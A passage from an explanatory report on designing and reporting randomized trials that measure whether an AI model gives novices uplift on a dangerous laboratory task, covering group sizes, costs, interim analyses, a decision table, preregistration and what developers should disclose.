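A harmless model would pass the whole trial about 84 percent of the time, because the taught group also has to succeed. For a model with moderate uplift, the trial would most likely be inconclusive, and the developer should know this before paying for it. With about 76 participants per group, as Active Site had, a harmless model would have passed the same test only about 62 percent of the time.

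The stricter significance threshold of 0.005 in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would raise the formula's figure for a 10-point margin from 119 to 189.

### What it would cost

Active Site spent $1.9 million on 153 people, or about $12,400 each. At that rate, 350 people would cost $4.3 million, but this estimate is too high because most of the cost was fixed. Someone has to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and equip a laboratory however many people take part.

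Suppose $1.2 million was fixed and the other $0.7 million rose with the number of participants, at about $4,600 each. The trial of M would then cost about $2.8 million, plus the teachers' pay. With a 5-point margin it would cost about $6.1 million, or nearly $16 million if M really adds 2 points. These figures are probably too low for the larger trials, because Active Site already ran morning and afternoon sessions, and several hundred more people would need another laboratory or later waves.

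That is a lot for one test, but good benchmarks are expensive too. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark cheaply on each new model, but models now tend to beat new benchmarks within months.

In the same post, Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool their money or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials. Under the invented cost split, each additional model needs 150 more people and about $0.7 million. Four companies that tested one model each against the same control and taught groups would spend about $4.9 million, or $1.2 million each instead of $2.8 million. But a control group that scored unusually high or low by chance would distort all four results in the same direction, so some of the savings should go toward making that group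 larger.

Pooling also makes it harder for one company to influence the result, but all the companies would still prefer to hear that their models are safe. Active Site's funders were the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. An industry body should not have a seat on that board, because a company whose model did badly would have reason to want the result kept quiet.

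### Looking at the results early

The trial takes eight weeks, and a developer with a model ready to ship may want to look at the results partway through. *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* (Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez, 2023) explains that researchers must plan such looks in the protocol and recruit more people to compensate, because each look adds a chance of error. If the developer tested M halfway and again at the end, each time at the 2.5 percent level, a model exactly at the margin would pass about 4 percent of the time.

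Two of the corrections that Saaibi Meléndez and colleagues describe are widely used. Pocock's method applies the same stricter threshold at every look and, for two looks, needs about 10 percent more people. The O'Brien-Fleming method requires very strong evidence at the first look and nearly the ordinary amount at the last, and needs less than 1 percent more people. The O'Brien-Fleming method suits this trial better. Under it, M could normally pass halfway through only if its users were doing worse than the control group, so the developer would seldom clear a model on half the data.

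Early looks that can only lead to more caution don't need this correction. Stopping the trial because M is doing alarmingly well, or tightening safeguards in the meantime, can't cause a dangerous model to pass. At worst, a harmless model loses its chance to pass. The developer can therefore set a low bar for acting on early signs of danger.

An early look is useful only if some people finish before others. Active Site's participants all worked through the same eight weeks, so a look in week four would have found hardly any completed tasks. Recruiting two waves of 175 would fix that and ease the shortage of laboratory space. After the first wave, researchers could check whether any of the 25 taught people had succeeded. If none had, they could make the task easier for the second wave, but they would have to leave the first wave out of the main analysis and recruit replacements. An independent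 committee should examine the early results, so that the people running the sessions don't learn which group is ahead.

### What the developer does with the answer

The trial can end in four ways, shown here with invented results:

| Outcome | Successes: control, M, taught | Uplift from M in points (95% interval) | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the margin | 9 of 150, 10 of 150, 20 of 50 | +1 (−5 to +7) | Release M with the planned safeguards. Test again when the model or its tools improve. |
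| Above the margin | 9 of 150, 39 of 150, 20 of 50 | +20 (+12 to +28) | Restrict access, strengthen the safeguards, and test them before any wider release. |
| Inconclusive | 9 of 150, 18 of 150, 20 of 50 | +6 (−1 to +13) | Keep strong safeguards on, as if M were above the margin. Decide whether a larger trial is worth the money. |
| Invalid | 9 of 150, 10 of 150, 5 of 50 | +1 (−5 to +7) | Keep strong safeguards on. Change the task or allow more time, and repeat the trial. |

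M gets the same result in the first and last rows, but teaching added 34 points in the first and only 4 in the last. An uplift above the margin counts even if the taught group does badly.

If nine people in the control group succeed, M passes with up to 14 successes, and the result is inconclusive at 15. A developer that got 15 would be tempted to recruit a few more people and test again. Repeating this until the model passes defeats the purpose of the test, so the original plan has to include any extension. An extension may also be too small to settle the result. If M's true uplift is 6 points, showing that it is below 10 takes about 1,060 people per group.

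If the developer treats an inconclusive result like a bad one, it will apply safeguards to some harmless models, since about 9 percent of them would get an inconclusive result in this trial. The developer can reduce this problem by running a larger trial or exempting trusted users from the safeguards.

If the plan was to publish M's weights, the last three outcomes all mean not publishing them yet.

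### What to register and what to report

The developer should register its plan before the first participant starts, either in public or with a credible outside body. The plan should contain:

- the estimand, comparator, endpoint and margin, with the assumptions about harm behind the margin
- the group sizes, and the success rates that the researchers assumed in choosing them
- the version of M, which safeguards are off, and how participants will learn to use it
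- the statistical test, the analysis sets, and the result that the taught group must reach
- any early looks, who will see them, and what would stop the trial
- the decision table
- the exact time at which the computer will draw the random numbers that assign the groups.

The last item comes from Hong and colleagues, who registered the times in advance and took their random numbers from a public source run by a US government agency. Nobody could then rerun the assignment until the groups looked favorable. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began, but the detailed analysis plan only after it had started, while they were still blinded. Registering both at the start would be better. A developer could also collect outside predictions, as Parry and colleagues did for Active Site, so that it can't claim afterwards that everyone expected the result.

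Registering the decision table is the part companies are most likely to resist. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues ask for something close to it. They say a developer should report which results would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered them beforehand. In their invented example, a company tells two government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions are met, one of which is a novice uplift of at least 30 points. The form is right, but the threshold is lenient, because 30 points would mean six additional deaths a year on the central guesses used earlier.

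STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report can satisfy each one fully, partly or not at all. They are written for benchmarks, and an appendix offers only preliminary advice on uplift trials, from interviews with people who have run them. The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* do cover such trials, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves the research. Between them, they suggest that the developer should report:

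- how many people applied, took part, dropped out and entered each analysis, and how the researchers recruited and paid them
- successes in all three groups, with the uplift, its interval and the method used to calculate it
- how much participants used M, and how many in the control group used AI
- every departure from the registered plan, with the reason
- who paid, who could influence the design or publication, and any support from the company whose model was on trial
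- how long the safety team had to study the results before release, and whether anyone on it disagreed with the conclusion.

The guidelines also supply a template for the main claim, which leaves a company no place to write "M is safe." For the first row of the decision table, the template would read: "Among laboratory novices attempting these tasks, access to M changed the success rate by 1 point (95% interval −5 to +7), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks. Applying this to other people, tasks or models requires more evidence."

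The developer can't publish all of this, for security reasons. Under the guidelines, researchers should put their data, code and prompts in public archives. But transcripts from a model with its safeguards off may contain dangerous answers even when the task is harmless, because participants can ask anything. McCaslin and colleagues would let the developer leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. The institute could rerun the analysis on the full data to check the result. Readers would still have to trust the institute, which is better than trusting the developer.

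Most of the important numbers need no such protection, because an attacker learns nothing about how to build a weapon from the group sizes, the success counts or the margin. A result above the margin is more sensitive, since attackers can learn from it which model is worth trying. The developer could reasonably delay publishing that result until the stronger safeguards are working, as long as it tells the government at once and sets a publication date.
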